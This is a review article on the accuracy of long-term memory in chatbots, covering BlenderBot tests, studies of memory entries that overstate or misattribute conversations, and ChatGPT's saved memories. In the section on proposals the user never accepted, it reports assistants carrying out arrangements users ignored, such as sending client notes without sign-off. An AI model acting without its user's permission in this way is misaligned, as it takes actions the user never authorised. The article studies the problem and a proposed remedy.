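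At launch, Facebook also reported a reduction in hallucinations, with factual errors falling from 9.1% of replies with BlenderBot 1 to 3.0% with BlenderBot 2. This came from a separate test of knowledgeable conversation in which BlenderBot 2 searched the internet. The errors were about the world, so the result is not evidence that the model remembered its users accurately. When the same model could choose between searching the internet, consulting its memory and doing neither, the rate was 6.0%. The higher rate doesn't show that memory caused errors, because the model may have searched less.

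### What later tests of the BlenderBot models found

Outside researchers soon looked for BlenderBot 2's weaknesses, mostly in its use of the internet. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *There is no rose without a thorn*, talked to the chatbot and sorted its failures into eight groups, such as bad search queries, outdated web pages and an inability to read tables. None of the groups is for false memories. In the closest example, the user had said that Einstein had three children, and the chatbot agreed but then listed two sons and two daughters. Lee and colleagues treat this as a problem with numbers. They also criticize Multi-Session Chat for lacking clear standards on what separates one session from the next, and say its training data made the chatbot bring up the user's history and its own persona too much. Their paper gives examples but no rates, so it isn't evidence that false memories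 were rare.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), a study from Emory University, did include a label for replies in which the chatbot "contradicts or misremembers something the user said earlier in the dialogue". The researchers collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, one of them BlenderBot 2 without internet search, and had trained annotators label every reply. They report that self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetitions appeared in about 5% of the replies overall. The students could invent personal details, but this didn't affect the labels because the annotators compared the replies with the conversation, not with the students' lives. Every conversation was a single session of about 30 messages, so the study provides little evidence about what BlenderBot 2 would have remembered a week later.

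Facebook researchers found a related weakness in models that had no memory store. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) trained BlenderBot 1 further on fantasy role-play, in which each speaker plays a named character with a description. Crowdworkers then chatted with the model and marked replies in which it mistook its own identity. In one example, the model plays a kitchen helper begging a hunter for meat, then describes itself as "just a poor hunter trying to make a living".

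| Model | Replies with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot 1, reads 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| BlenderBot 1, reads 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Best method tested | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| People | 1.34% | 5% |

Letting the model read the whole conversation did not help. Shuster and colleagues conclude that it made the problem worse, though with about 100 conversations per model the difference could be due to chance. In the best method, the decoder read the character information a second time while writing, and a separate classifier, trained to tell who was speaking, picked the candidate reply that best fitted the character. This combination cut the rate of mistaken replies by 65%.

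The setting is artificial, but a model that can confuse two characters when both names are in its context window could also misread a stored line that depends on knowing who "I" is.

BlenderBot 3, which Meta (formerly Facebook) released in August 2022, stored lines of this kind. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the message "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes the memory "I have a black cat." The largest version had 175 billion parameters. A single language model wrote the memories, recalled them and generated replies, and a control code indicated which task came next. Multi-Session Chat was its only training data for writing memories. If it found nothing to store, it output "no persona", the counterpart of the earlier "no summary".

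Two details of this design leave room for error. The memory writer received only the last turn, while BlenderBot 2's summarizer had the dialogue history. The last turn is enough to record the black cat, but not to tell what "it's all true" refers to or that the user is role-playing. To recall a memory, the model read the stored lines and wrote out the one it selected as relevant, so in principle it could alter the line. Shuster and colleagues trained the model to copy passages from web pages word for word to guard against made-up facts, but the memory writer had no such safeguard because its job was to rephrase. Nobody appears to have measured how often either step went wrong.

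Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, where users could open the memory and read what the chatbot had noted about them. This could have produced the first count of false memories from ordinary users, but the feedback form had no specific option for reporting them. A user who disliked a reply could choose "Off Topic / Ignoring me", "Nonsensical / Incorrect", "Rude / Inappropriate", "Looks like Spam / Ads" or "Other". False memories would presumably have gone under "Nonsensical / Incorrect", along with every other kind of mistake. Users chose that option for 1.10% of the largest model's 9,197 messages, but this is not an error rate because about 93% of messages received no feedback.

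Crowdworkers who chatted briefly with the models judged 87.0% of BlenderBot 1's replies consistent, compared with 83.0% for BlenderBot 2 and 85.8% for the largest BlenderBot 3. These ratings give no sign that adding long-term memory made the chatbots more consistent, though it had little chance to help in single conversations. ParlAI later released a further version, BlenderBot 3x, along with six million chat interactions, and reported that training on those interactions raised the share of "good" messages from 85.3% to 94.4%.

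## Summaries that say more than the conversation did

A memory entry can misreport a conversation even if every detail in it comes from that conversation. In HaluMem's synthetic dialogues, a character named Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, is said to have a supportive social network. A language model that wrote memory entries from these dialogues recorded that she is actively building the academy with her network's support. The model turned a hope into an activity and linked the support to the academy, though nothing in the dialogues connected them.

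In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) report summaries that say more than the original conversations did. They compared 400 memory entries with the conversations behind them, a step that the tests of the BlenderBot models left out. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had written about real users.

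### How true details make a false entry

The smallest change a summary can make is to drop a qualifier such as "may" or "reportedly". Memory systems shorten text, and their designers tune them for length, speed and accurate retrieval, none of which penalizes dropping a qualifier.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested how easily summaries lose the doubt attached to a claim. Each of 60 claims came in two versions, one with the doubt in brackets and one with it in a separate field labeled "certainty". A Claude model then had to summarize eight notes, including the claim, in 25 or 12 words. Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 14.4% of trials with brackets and 30.3% with the field, and Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 40.8% and 56.1%. These word limits are far tighter than any commercial assistant needs, so the rates themselves mean little outside the experiment. But both versions had the same content,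 and the models were more likely to drop the doubt when it looked like an aside.

Ordinary memory software also drops doubts without such tight limits. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested the memory products mem0 and LangMem on ten constructed cases in which someone only mentioned that a colleague had been promoted. Both products stored a flat statement that she had administrator access in all ten cases, while a store of verbatim messages always kept the original wording. Kwon wrote the cases to contain hedged remarks and used the same extraction model with both products, so the results show that the error happens readily, but not how often real conversations would lead to it.

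A plan can become a fact in the same way. One LoCoMo character has swapped his car's engine and modified its suspension, and says he is now learning about body modifications, but the entry lists all three modifications as done. In another LoCoMo conversation, Tim is learning the violin and has been playing the piano again for about four months, but in the entry he has been learning the violin for about four months. Sam is still learning to draw and has been frustrated with his new phone, but the writer recorded that he has taken up drawing despite occasional frustration with his progress.

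The most common of these errors varies with what people talk about. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, had a model write memory entries from old business emails and found 29 bad ones in a labeled sample. Only two had lost a hedge or another limit on the claim. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred, such as "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", from an email that merely asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. In conversations that Kwon had filled with hearsay, lost hedges and limits accounted for 11 of 20 bad entries. One person labeled the entries and, when relabeling 40, gave the same label to only 28, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

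A summary can also record an assistant's suggestion as the user's preference, as happened with a recommendation of author-read audiobooks in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026).

### Checking every part of an entry

Liu and Zhao's test is to split an entry into everything that has to be true for the whole entry to be true. They call these parts semantic obligations, and they include relations and qualifications as well as plain facts. If $O(m)$ is the set of obligations of an entry $m$, and $E$ is the available evidence from the conversations, then

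$$m \text{ is supported by } E \iff \text{every } o \in O(m) \text{ is supported by } E.$$

Their example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." Suppose the user wrote in May that they had moved to Boston, and in June that they had started a new job. The entry has these obligations:

- The user moved to Boston. The May message supports this.
- The user has a new job. The June message supports this.
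- The move and the job have both happened, so neither is only a plan. Both messages support this.
- The job caused the move. Neither message supports this, because the user may have found the job after arriving.

The entry fails because it says more about why the user moved than the conversation did. Most readers would guess that the job had something to do with the move, but if the user later loses the job, a chatbot working from this entry could conclude that they have nothing to keep them in Boston.

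To label real entries, Liu and Zhao had models answer up to three questions about each obligation: whether it is definite enough to be true or false, whether any of the passages establish it, and whether any establish the opposite. A fixed rule then turned the answers into a label. Asking about support and contradiction separately prevents a lack of evidence from counting as evidence against a claim. This method also made the labels steadier. When Liu and Zhao reworded the instructions, agreement was 0.81 to 0.91 for answers to the simpler questions, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for labels that a model chose directly.

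The test is much stricter than it looks, because a writer can get nearly every part right and still produce about one bad entry in five. For 160 of the entries, Liu and Zhao give a full count of 643 obligations, or about four per entry. If each obligation independently had a 94.6% chance of being supported, all four would be supported only about 80% of the time ($0.946^4 \approx 0.80$).

### What 400 entries contained

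Half of the 400 unedited entries came from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium. For each entry, the writer had cited the passages it was supposedly based on. Liu and Zhao first had each entry judged against those passages alone, then again with up to 12 more that a keyword search found in the conversations before the entry was written. Earlier memory entries did not count as evidence.

| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
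| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported by the writer's citations | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of insufficient cases rescued by the wider search | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Based on the citations alone, around half of the entries would have seemed unsupported. Most of those entries were supported, but their citations were incomplete. After the wider search, 17% to 21% of entries were still unsupported, depending on the dataset. Of the 391 entries with a settled label, 313 were supported and 78 (20%) were not.

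Citations can also make a bad entry look good. The entry about Tim's violin passed when the model was given only the cited passages, but failed when the model was given more of the conversation.

In the 160 entries with a full count, only 4 of 631 final labels were "contradicted". One of the few clear cases is the entry that Calvin was excited about a "new" collaboration with Frank Ocean, when he had said he would continue an existing one. Nearly all the other failures were claims that the conversation neither confirmed nor contradicted. A system that checks only for contradictions would miss almost all of these failures.

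The 20% figure may be somewhat too high or too low for these dialogues. It may be too high because the keyword search may have missed passages that supported an entry. Liu and Zhao left cases unresolved where the search hit its limit, but they accept that a failed search doesn't prove the support is absent. The labels came from two separate runs of a model, with another settling disagreements, and people reviewed only a sample, agreeing with 96.0% of the labels they checked. The figure may be too low because the evidence stopped at the moment of writing, so entries that later became false still count as supported.

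The dialogues are the bigger limitation. An describes LoCoMo's as fictional and machine-generated, and HaluMem's are synthetic too. Chen and colleagues designed HaluMem's scoring, which also checks extracted entries for hallucination but starts from a list of reference memories for each session.

### Why models miss these errors

Liu and Zhao then tested whether a language model could catch the 78 unsupported entries before a system stored them. They tested three open models of moderate size: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the share of these entries that each model missed.

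| Checker | Citations only | Wider history | Wider history and a list of obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Even in the best result, 46 of the 78 bad entries got through. That version of Gemma also kept 93.9% of the supported entries, so bad entries would make up about 13.5% of the store, compared with 20% without a checker. With Llama, which had the worst result, they would make up 18.7%. The differences between the columns are uncertain because they are based on only 78 entries, and Liu and Zhao could not statistically confirm Qwen's improvement from 84.6% to 76.9%.

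Showing the checker more of the conversation helped it keep good entries with incomplete citations. Gemma kept 58.0% of these entries when it saw only the citations and 95.5% when it saw the wider history. But both Gemma and Llama also let through more bad entries when they saw more of the conversation.

In a controlled experiment with 70 matched sets of examples, Liu and Zhao kept the entry the same and varied where the relevant facts appeared. When the facts were spread across the conversation, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the false entries if it judged each entry as a whole, and 11.4% if it had a list of obligations. Liu and Zhao then replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages of similar length. Qwen's acceptance rate for the same false entries fell from 65–88% to 0–10%, depending on the method. So Qwen could reject an entry when the conversation contained no evidence related to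 it. It was misled when it found evidence of the move and evidence of the job, and treated these as evidence that one caused the other. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox, because valid entries often need facts from several places too.

Splitting an entry into separate facts doesn't solve the problem if the relation between them is lost. On another set of 512 constructed records, Qwen caught 16.5% of unsupported relations when it checked isolated claims, and Gemma and Llama caught none. When the models separately checked each thing that needed support, including the relations, Gemma caught 98.7%. But Gemma then rejected 23.1% of the valid entries that depended on several passages, and Qwen still caught only 29.1% of the unsupported relations.

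Longer checklists can make models reject supported entries. Liu and Zhao took supported entries and asked the checker to verify four additional true obligations. Qwen's acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. The test is a good definition of support, but these models can't be trusted to apply it. The study's labels also came from models, so they call for some caution, although the simpler questions and the human review should have prevented or caught much of this error.

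All three checkers are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model might do far better on the same entries, but the study gives no evidence either way.

### Rewriting an entry, and answering from it

Later rewriting can remove qualifications that survived the first summary. Liu and Zhao followed entries through four rounds of consolidation and recorded changes in when something happened and in how certain it was, such as a plan rewritten as something already done.

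| Model and type of change | After extraction | After round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, time | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, certainty | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, time | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, certainty | 12.0% | 92.6% |

This is alarming for any product that keeps rewriting its notes, but the rounds are not strictly comparable. The set of entries, the writer's settings and the number of citations all varied between them, and Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive. The table therefore does not give a rate of decay per rewrite. Still, the rise is so steep, and so similar in both models, that these differences seem unlikely to explain all of it.

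Liu and Zhao measured how a bad entry affects a reply by giving a model the same question and context with a correct entry, a distorted one or none. The distorted entry raised the failure rate by 83.8 percentage points for Qwen, 92.2 for Llama and 93.0 for Gemma. Removing the correct entry raised the failure rate by 92.8 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it.

The design nearly guaranteed these numbers, because each question about a distorted entry was about exactly the part that had changed, and the model couldn't find the right answer elsewhere in the context. The test also used only 39 pairs of entries. The result shows that these models use what the memory store gives them, but not that a distorted entry spoils 90% of replies, since most questions to a chatbot have nothing to do with the distorted part.

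### What ChatGPT wrote about real users

Dash and colleagues studied entries from ChatGPT's saved memories, the older list of notes that it wrote during conversations. ChatGPT used an internal tool called "bio" to store, change or delete entries. Users' data exports included ChatGPT's messages to this tool, so researchers could match each entry with the user's message just before it.

The study drew on 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their data under EU privacy law and donated it. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each.

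Users had asked for very few of these. Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory" and found them in 84 cases, or 4%. The other 96% had no detectable request. The listed phrases are all English, and many participants mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for phrases in several languages, allowed for typing errors, and got almost the same result. Of 7,051 memory logs from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 95.36% had no detectable request. So most of the "strong cues" that OpenAI says ChatGPT relied on must have been something other than a request.

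This matters for accuracy because a user who asks ChatGPT to remember something has usually worded it themselves and will look for the result, but may not know that an unrequested entry exists to be checked. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear.

According to the abstract, the main accuracy result is that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, although the abstract's wording suggests that someone judged each entry and 84% passed. The remaining 16% is the average share of unmatched words, so it doesn't measure how many entries are wrong.

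Word overlap is also a poor test of support. The made-up user wrote, "I may apply to nursing school if my sister's asthma settles." Of the seven words in the false entry "The user has applied to nursing school", only "to", "nursing" and "school" appear in the message, an overlap of 43%. But the history that Dash and colleagues used for the 84% average also included ChatGPT's earlier memory entries. If one of those reads "The user has a sister", then "the", "user" and "has" match as well, and the false entry's overlap rises to 86%, above the average. When Dash and colleagues compared entries only with the user's messages from the same conversation, the average fell to 63%.

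A better guide is a second measure, for which GPT-4o read each entry and rated its support on a five-point scale.

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of entries | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | 1,580 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 290 |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 100 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | 80 |

If only the bottom two ratings count as failures, 9% of the entries failed. If inferences count too, the figure is 23%.

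One user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT stored that they want to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. GPT-4o classified this memory as an inference, and few people would object to it. Another user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported. The user probably likes Nirvana, but they could have been making a playlist for someone else.

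Dash and colleagues found information about the user's state of mind in 52% of entries in this data, and most of those recorded a desire or preference. People often reveal preferences through their requests without stating them, so recording preferences requires more guessing than recording names and dates.

Some of the low ratings were undeserved. GPT-4o was not given uploaded files, so it could mark a correct entry as unsupported if the information came from one. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. GPT-4o was also given only the user's messages, so an accurate entry about something ChatGPT had written would look unsupported.

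Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting traits and removed the time limits that users had given. One of their examples, with identifying details changed, is an entry that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Six months later, an entry like this reads as a chronic illness, even if the user had a cold. They don't report how often this happened, and their study doesn't provide a second estimate because they measured privacy risks and did not check whether the conversations supported the entries.

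### Whether the two studies disagree

Liu and Zhao found that 20% of entries were unsupported, while GPT-4o gave one of the two lowest ratings to only 9% of ChatGPT's entries, though the real difference is probably smaller.

Part of the difference comes from the definition. Liu and Zhao failed an entry if any part of it lacked support, while GPT-4o rated each entry as a whole and had a middle category for reasonable inferences. If 80% of the "logically inferred" entries failed the stricter test, the total for ChatGPT would also be about 20%. An 80% failure rate seems high, given how harmless the published examples of inferences are, but some of them would certainly fail.

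GPT-4o may also have rated some entries too highly. It judged each entry as a whole, and could easily have accepted a change from "may apply" to "has applied" as a paraphrase. Checkers that judged entries this way in Liu and Zhao's study accepted 67% to 90% of the unsupported ones. Two of Dash's team checked 50 of GPT-4o's ratings and agreed with them 93.7% of the time on average. But they drew ten entries from each point on the scale, so only 20 came from the top two ratings. Even if all 20 were correct, up to 14% of the highly rated entries could still be wrong at the 95% confidence level.

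Using earlier memory entries as evidence has a similar effect. If ChatGPT stored a false statement and later repeated it, the first entry could count as support for the second, a possibility Liu and Zhao ruled out.

The material also differs. Many of ChatGPT's entries were short notes about something the user had just written, such as "User prefers work-life balance". A note like that is easier to get right than a summary that combines facts from several conversations. ChatGPT may also have been better at writing memories than the systems that Liu and Zhao tested.

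The studies neither contradict nor confirm each other. Nobody appears to have applied the stricter test to the donated ChatGPT entries, with uploaded files and the assistant's replies included. The published examples suggest that a result between 10% and 20% is more likely than 2% or 40%, but this is only a guess.

### What one wrong entry in six would mean

The 84% figure means that roughly one in six words were unmatched. That is close to 17%, the lower end of Liu and Zhao's range, but their figure is a share of entries rather than words.

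At this rate, a user with 100 entries would have about 17 unsupported ones. Under the older system, OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT always considered saved memories in its replies, so all 17 could have been available each time the user asked something. If a retriever instead selected five entries at random, the chance of including at least one bad entry would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 60\%.$$

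Most of those replies would still be fine, because the question wouldn't touch the unsupported part. A user who read through the list might not spot all 17, since entries like the one about Tim's violin are made of familiar details. At GPT-4o's rate of 9%, the same user would have about nine bad entries, and the average participant in Dash's study, who had 32 entries, would have about three.

None of these numbers applies directly to someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude today. The 17% comes from fictional characters who talk at length about their lives, while many real users mostly want a cover letter or a recipe. People who think aloud about what they might do give the writer many more chances to turn a possibility into a fact than people who state settled preferences. The entries in Dash's study came from a system that OpenAI has since rebuilt around background rewriting. The rewriting could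 correct old mistakes, or add new ones if it behaves like the models in Liu and Zhao's consolidation test. Users can also delete entries, and those who read their lists will have removed some of the worst.

The rate also gives every error the same weight. Calling a continuing collaboration "new" counts as one unsupported entry, and so would recording a possible diagnosis as confirmed.

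## Losing track of who said it, about whom, and how seriously

A short memory entry can leave out who said something, whom it was about, or whether the speaker was stating a fact, asking a question, making a proposal, agreeing to one, joking or writing fiction. Losing any of these details produces a misattribution, even if they were clear in the conversation and every remaining word of the entry is right.

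The sentence "User prefers evening classes" has no room for these distinctions. It names one person, who appears to be both the subject of the claim and its source, and its plain present tense makes the preference look settled. Very different conversations can therefore end up as the same entry:

| Conversation | What the entry loses |
| --- | --- |
| The user said that they prefer evening classes. | Nothing |
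| The assistant recommended evening classes, and the user changed the subject. | The speaker |
| The user said that their sister prefers evening classes. | The subject |
| The user asked whether evening classes would suit them. | The standing (a question) |
| The user said it while playing Dana, the nurse in the practice interview. | The standing (fiction) |

A statement's standing also includes how widely it applies. In *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, "I usually spend forty dollars" is a lasting fact, "Only sixty tonight" applies to one errand, and "tell him I'll call back" is something the user did not address to the assistant. *Jarvis* stores only the first in the user's profile. A preference also differs from a permission, since someone may dislike sales pitches without wanting an assistant to decline them unasked. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) accordingly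 keeps facts about the user apart from entries about how the assistant should work with that user.

### Proposals the user never accepted

Clark and Schaefer argued in 1989 that people in a conversation build up common ground, meaning the things they have established between them. A remark becomes part of it only after the other person gives enough evidence of having understood and accepted it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* tests whether assistants with memory respect this difference. Its researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, the user mentions an invitation from Marta, a friend from painting class. The assistant says that it will accept, and that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions, which makes 800 test cases:

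- The user agrees and makes this the default.
- The user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.
- The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class.
- The user agrees and later changes the arrangement.
- The assistant never makes the proposal.

In every version, months after the conversation about Marta, the user mentions that Kevin from work has invited them to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept the invitation if the user had agreed to the default, and check first if the user had asked about grass stains.

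The main score, sensitivity, compares the first two versions. If $s(x)$ is 1 when the assistant does the right thing in case $x$ and 0 otherwise, then over $n$ pairs

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i^{\text{accepted}})\, s(x_i^{\text{ignored}}).$$

The assistant gets credit for a pair only if it both acts after the user agreed and asks after the user ignored the proposal. An assistant that always acts or always asks scores 0, and one that decided each case by coin toss would average 0.25. The table gives each model's score with nothing from the earlier sessions, with the full conversations, and with each of four memory systems.

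| Model | Nothing | Full conversations | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The best score, 0.23, is slightly below what a coin flip would score. The models mostly did the same thing whether or not the user had agreed, rather than choosing at random. Gemini carried out 72% to 84% of the proposals the user had ignored, depending on the memory system. Ordinary memory tests don't reveal this weakness. With Qwen, MemOS scored 0.75 on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts and 0.11 on this test.

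The low scores with the full conversations are the most surprising, because the models had every word of the earlier sessions. In one scenario, the assistant had proposed sending market notes to clients without sign-off, and the user had responded by asking about the next Warriors home game. When the user later mentioned that a note for a client was ready in draft, all four models sent it. Keeping transcripts doesn't solve the problem by itself. Even with the full conversations, an ignored proposal made the models 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out the arrangement than if the assistant had never proposed it.

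All four are small, fast models, and a stronger one might do better. But extra reasoning helped DeepSeek only a little, raising its score with the full conversations from 0.06 to 0.16. It did far better when the researchers supplied each proposal and whether the user had accepted it, scoring 0.43 without reasoning and 0.73 with it. When they supplied the proposals without the user's decisions, it scored only 0.04 and 0.07. DeepSeek could use the user's decision when told it, but rarely worked it out from the conversation.

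Agreement is also hard to retrieve because people express it in few words. "Perfect, make that the default going forward" doesn't mention invitations, so a search for entries about invitations may miss it. A-Mem's stores contained enough information to tell acceptance from silence in 94% of pairs, but the entries it retrieved never contained enough.

### From suggestion to stored fact

The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which write their own memories. When these agents stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. They didn't store every proposal, so the share of all ignored proposals that became false entries was lower. The last column below is the product of the other two.

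| Agent and model | Ignored proposals stored | Stored ones recorded as confirmed | False entries per 100 ignored proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 63 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 19 |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 40 |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 29 |

OpenJarvis stored proposals the user accepted about as often as ones the user ignored (41% with Qwen and 28% with DeepSeek). This may be because it extracts facts one turn at a time. The researchers had to turn on its memory, which is off by default.

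These rates vary between memory systems. In a smaller experiment with 40 scenarios, Mem0 turned 10% of the ignored proposals it stored into general preferences, and MemOS turned 2%.

### The Grounding Layer

The remedy that the researchers propose, the Grounding Layer, adds three parts to an existing assistant without retraining the model:

1. After each session, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each line records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation shows this. A proposal from the assistant stays "pending" until the user accepts it.
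2. Before an action with consequences, such as a purchase, the assistant's model finds the relevant line. Fixed rules then allow the action or require the assistant to ask.
3. If the action passes, software retrieves six related exchanges from the original conversations, and the model looks for proposals or changes that the ledger missed.

The researchers tried this with DeepSeek and Qwen, giving each model the full conversations and then each of the four memory systems. Sensitivity rose in all ten combinations. With the full conversations, DeepSeek's score went up from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49. The share of cases in which the assistant acted without permission fell from 22–57% to 8–13%.

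These are large gains, but even the best combination got 44% of the pairs wrong. The ledger's categories also closely match the versions in the test, and the rules in step 2 are much the same as the scoring rules, so the layer will probably help less where agreement is vaguer. Part of the gain doesn't depend on the ledger. With MemOS, a version with the same rules and access to the old conversations but no ledger scored 0.27 for DeepSeek and 0.36 for Qwen, against 0.44 and 0.41 with the ledger. The difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek.

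### The same claim from a different source

An assistant can also pick up claims from web pages, databases and other people's messages. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether memory writers keep such claims apart from what the user said. They made 350 pairs from 50 customer-service conversations. Both halves of a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in one half, while in the other it comes from the assistant or a software tool and the user never endorses it. For example, the user says that their home city is Asterhaven in one half, and a tool's output mentions a third-party report that it is in the other.

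Zhan and colleagues combined seven prompts for writing memories, most of them adapted from real products, with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model recorded at least some of the unendorsed claims as plain facts, preferences, decisions or rules. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one of Mem0's prompts, stored none of the 350 unendorsed claims.

On average, the writers upgraded 17.8% of unendorsed claims in this way, kept 8.2% with their source and left out 74.0%. The upgrade rate is therefore low mostly because the writers omitted so many claims, and about 68% of those they stored lost their source. The writers stored 61.5% of the claims that came from the user but only 26.0% of the others, so they seem to have used the source in deciding what to store and then left it out of the entry.

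Better instructions helped a lot. Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in the conversation and told the writer to store it. In one version, they also told it to preserve the source.

| Instructions | Stored without its source | Stored with its source | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store what will be useful later | 21.6% | 3.7% | 74.7% |
| Store the marked claim | 55.8% | 27.7% | 16.5% |
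| Store the marked claim and preserve its source | 9.9% | 72.6% | 17.5% |

With the last set of instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the source of 0.6% of the claims and GPT-5.5 of 2.3%, but GPT-5.4 mini still lost 29.7%.

The assistant's own suggestions were one of seven categories in this test. The writers stored 27% of them and recorded just under half of those as the user's decisions. The rate was much higher for Hermes and OpenJarvis, at 86% to 100%. The tests differ in their writers, conversations and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Reports about the user had the worst results, and 39% of all the third-party reports became facts in the user's profile.

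Zhan and colleagues then gave models an entry and a task that depended on it, such as filling in the user's home city. When the entry no longer named its source, the models used the claim in 50.3% of cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of cases where they should. The two rates had to be close because the models saw the same text in both cases. Even when the entry named the source, as in "A third-party report says", the models still used 40.5% of the unendorsed claims. Adding a formal label, with a rule about what each label permits, reduced this to 2.7%.

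Models are quite good at tracing an entry to its source if asked while the conversation is still available. Given a numbered conversation and a list of finished entries, the seven models picked the exact message behind an entry 86% to 93% of the time. When Zhan and colleagues had one of these models label every entry in a complete system, unauthorized actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the system completed about as many permitted tasks (140, compared with 139 before).

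These labels depend only on whether a message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. They would correctly mark evening classes as the assistant's idea, but they would also give Dana's ten years on a ward the highest label, because the user typed those words.

### Facts about somebody else

People often ask chatbots questions for someone else. In a hypothetical case from the Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, a parent asks about symptoms of ADHD because of their child, and weeks later gets productivity advice for attention difficulties that the parent doesn't have. If the parent mentioned the child, the memory system left the child out of its entry. If the parent only asked what the signs of ADHD are, the system couldn't have determined whom the question was about, but the entry "The user asked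 about signs of ADHD" would still be correct.

Google's best-known example, from *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), is also hypothetical. A user has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, and Gemini concludes that they love golf, when they actually love their son and go there for him. Personal Intelligence, which the article announces, lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services as well as chats. A photo shows where someone was but seldom why, so it is even weaker evidence of a fact's standing than a conversation is.

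*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that Google's engineers saw Gemini attribute a family member's interests to the user during testing, but gives no rate. Its example, a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought as a present for their brother, is made up.

When people share an account, "the user" could mean any of them. The Hindustan Times' reprint describes one person polishing a résumé and another, on the same account, later getting job-search suggestions. This example is also hypothetical, but Venkatachary names shared household accounts as a cause of such mix-ups. A voice assistant could in principle tell people apart by their voices, but *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) points out that it may create a second profile for a returning speaker it doesn't recognize, or store information under the wrong name if it mistakes one person for another.

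An entry that names the right person can still mislead if two people share the name. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built a test in which 223 of 1,200 requests were ambiguous in this way. For 145 of them (65%), the system put a fact about the wrong person into the context window. In 94 of these cases it ranked the right fact first, so a test that checked only the top result would have missed the problem. A method that favored whoever the user was writing to, or had recently mentioned, reduced these errors on the artificial data but couldn't distinguish speakers with the same first name in LoCoMo.

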